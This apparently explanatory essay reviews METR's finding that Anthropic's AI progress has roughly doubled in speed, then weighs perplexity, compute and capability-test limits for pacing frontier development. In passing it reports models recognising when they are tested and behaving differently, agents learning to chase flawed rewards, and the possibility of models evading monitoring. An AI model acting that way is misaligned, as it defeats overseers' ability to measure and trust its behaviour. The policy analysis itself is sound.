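Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

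That is a reasonable argument for withholding a description of methods, but a weaker one for withholding every number, since a ratio between two growth rates gives competitors little to copy. Anthropic also had conflicting incentives. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but fast progress also makes its safety commitments more demanding.

Zvi found the result alarming but unsurprising, and thought it odd that METR had been surprised. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, because they thought diminishing returns would hold progress back unless some other input grew a great deal. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's earlier doubts make the finding somewhat more credible, since its researchers were not trying to confirm what they already believed.

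Zvi also writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. METR's data give much weaker support for this. METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it says it may have missed some. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that AI mostly assists people and doesn't yet make the most important contributions by itself.

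*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) focuses more on the difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

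Although 1.97 is less than 2, the difference means nothing with this much uncertainty. Anthropic could have told readers what it believed by writing "about two, and possibly more". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

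### Why proposals to slow down need a measure

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. But companies can't keep to an agreed pace, or show that they have kept to it, unless they agree on what to measure.

One option is a ceiling, such as "no model above a score of 170 until monitoring improves", which requires only that higher scores reliably mean more capable models. A speed limit, such as "no more than 10 points a year", also requires each point to represent the same increase in capability. The objections to METR's 1.9 therefore all apply to a speed limit, which is a good reason to prefer ceilings.

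A limit also gives developers close to it an incentive to make their models look weaker, whereas developers usually want them to look as capable as possible to attract customers. Secret questions and checks for leaked answers protect against inflated scores, but not against a company that doesn't try very hard on the test.

### Prediction error as a limit

Pachocki proposes shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone.

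Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over a text the model hasn't seen, where p is the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model behind its mathematical breakthroughs. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the actual next token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%.

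The measure doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark, and developers can use it before the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. A company could therefore stop before building the finished model.

Anthropic replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls prediction error, or loss, an excellent research tool but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main drawback is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. IT之家 gives these figures from Kaplan's comparison.

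| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical loss, but their AECI scores are up to 22 points apart. A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on AECI. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal loss, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140.

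Pachocki acknowledges this gap and adds that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. That minimum is above zero because some text is unpredictable. If it is 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 48% of the avoidable error, and going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of what remains, so the two steps look about equal. If it is 0.3, the figures are 25% and 15%, and the second step looks much smaller.

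Average error per token is also hard to compare between companies, because their software may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 200, but one company's software splits it into 250 tokens and the other's into 200. Their averages are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total error by the length of the text in bytes removes this difference. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own text, split into the same tokens, and got 0.819.

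Developers could get around a limit on perplexity by doing less pretraining and more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this could make models less safe, because flawed rewards can teach an agent to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger models showed slightly less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan is cautious about these results because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

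A developer could also get around the limit through the choice of text. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, and Pachocki admits that code is a poor guide to how capable GPT-2 and GPT-3 were because of what they were trained on. A developer could leave most code out of pretraining and teach it later. An independent body could make that harder by choosing varied texts and keeping them secret.

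### Computing power as a limit

Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is measured on a ratio scale, and auditors can check it against the chips a company owns.

Compute is only loosely connected to capability, because better algorithms get more from the same number of operations. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Zvi, prefers perplexity to compute because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the current acceleration. A company could also stay under a limit by training a small model on a larger model's answers, unless the rules counted the compute used for both.

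*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. Companies would log the chip hours each job uses and label the job as research, customer service, monitoring and so on. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%.

That cut is easier to verify than a change in capability, but it might slow progress less than it seems. If results were proportional to compute, the cut would reduce the pace of progress to 30% of its former level. If AI also made each hour of research compute 1.9 times as productive, the pace would fall only to 58%. Companies might also disguise research as customer service. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their scheme couldn't withstand determined cheating, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6%.

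### Capability tests and several measures together

Under Kaplan's alternative, companies would use capability indices such as the ECI on finished models, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research. They would also admit resident auditors and wait before using a new model to build its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

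An index of finished models comes closest to measuring what people want to limit, because it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. But it still covers mostly well-specified tasks, and it can be measured only once the model exists. Companies could also easily push it down. GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score was about five times as high with a better set-up, and a company near a limit would have an incentive to report the lower score. Auditors would have to run the tests themselves and try hard to get the best performance from the model.

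The models' behaviour may also distort test results. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which recent models were increasingly able to tell 19 alignment tests from 36 capability tests, often because a situation looked fake. A model that recognises a test of whether it can evade monitoring might behave differently in real use.

Using several measures makes evasion harder, because a company that replaces pretraining with reinforcement learning would look better on perplexity and worse on the capability index. But the agreement has to specify in advance what happens when the measures conflict. If companies may choose whichever measure allows them to continue, adding more measures weakens the limit. A stricter rule would make them pause when any one measure crosses its ceiling, though some of those pauses would be unnecessary. Pachocki also wants other measurements alongside perplexity, so the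 two companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give it.

### A statement of the finding

Someone who wanted to report METR's result accurately could write:

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own capability index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The index covers mainly well-specified tasks, and nobody has shown that each point represents the same amount of capability. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress on such tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thinks AI assistance now accounts for most of the speed-up,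 but Anthropic has withheld most of the key evidence.

A one-sentence headline could be "Anthropic's AI is probably improving faster than before, perhaps twice as fast, on tasks that are easy to grade".
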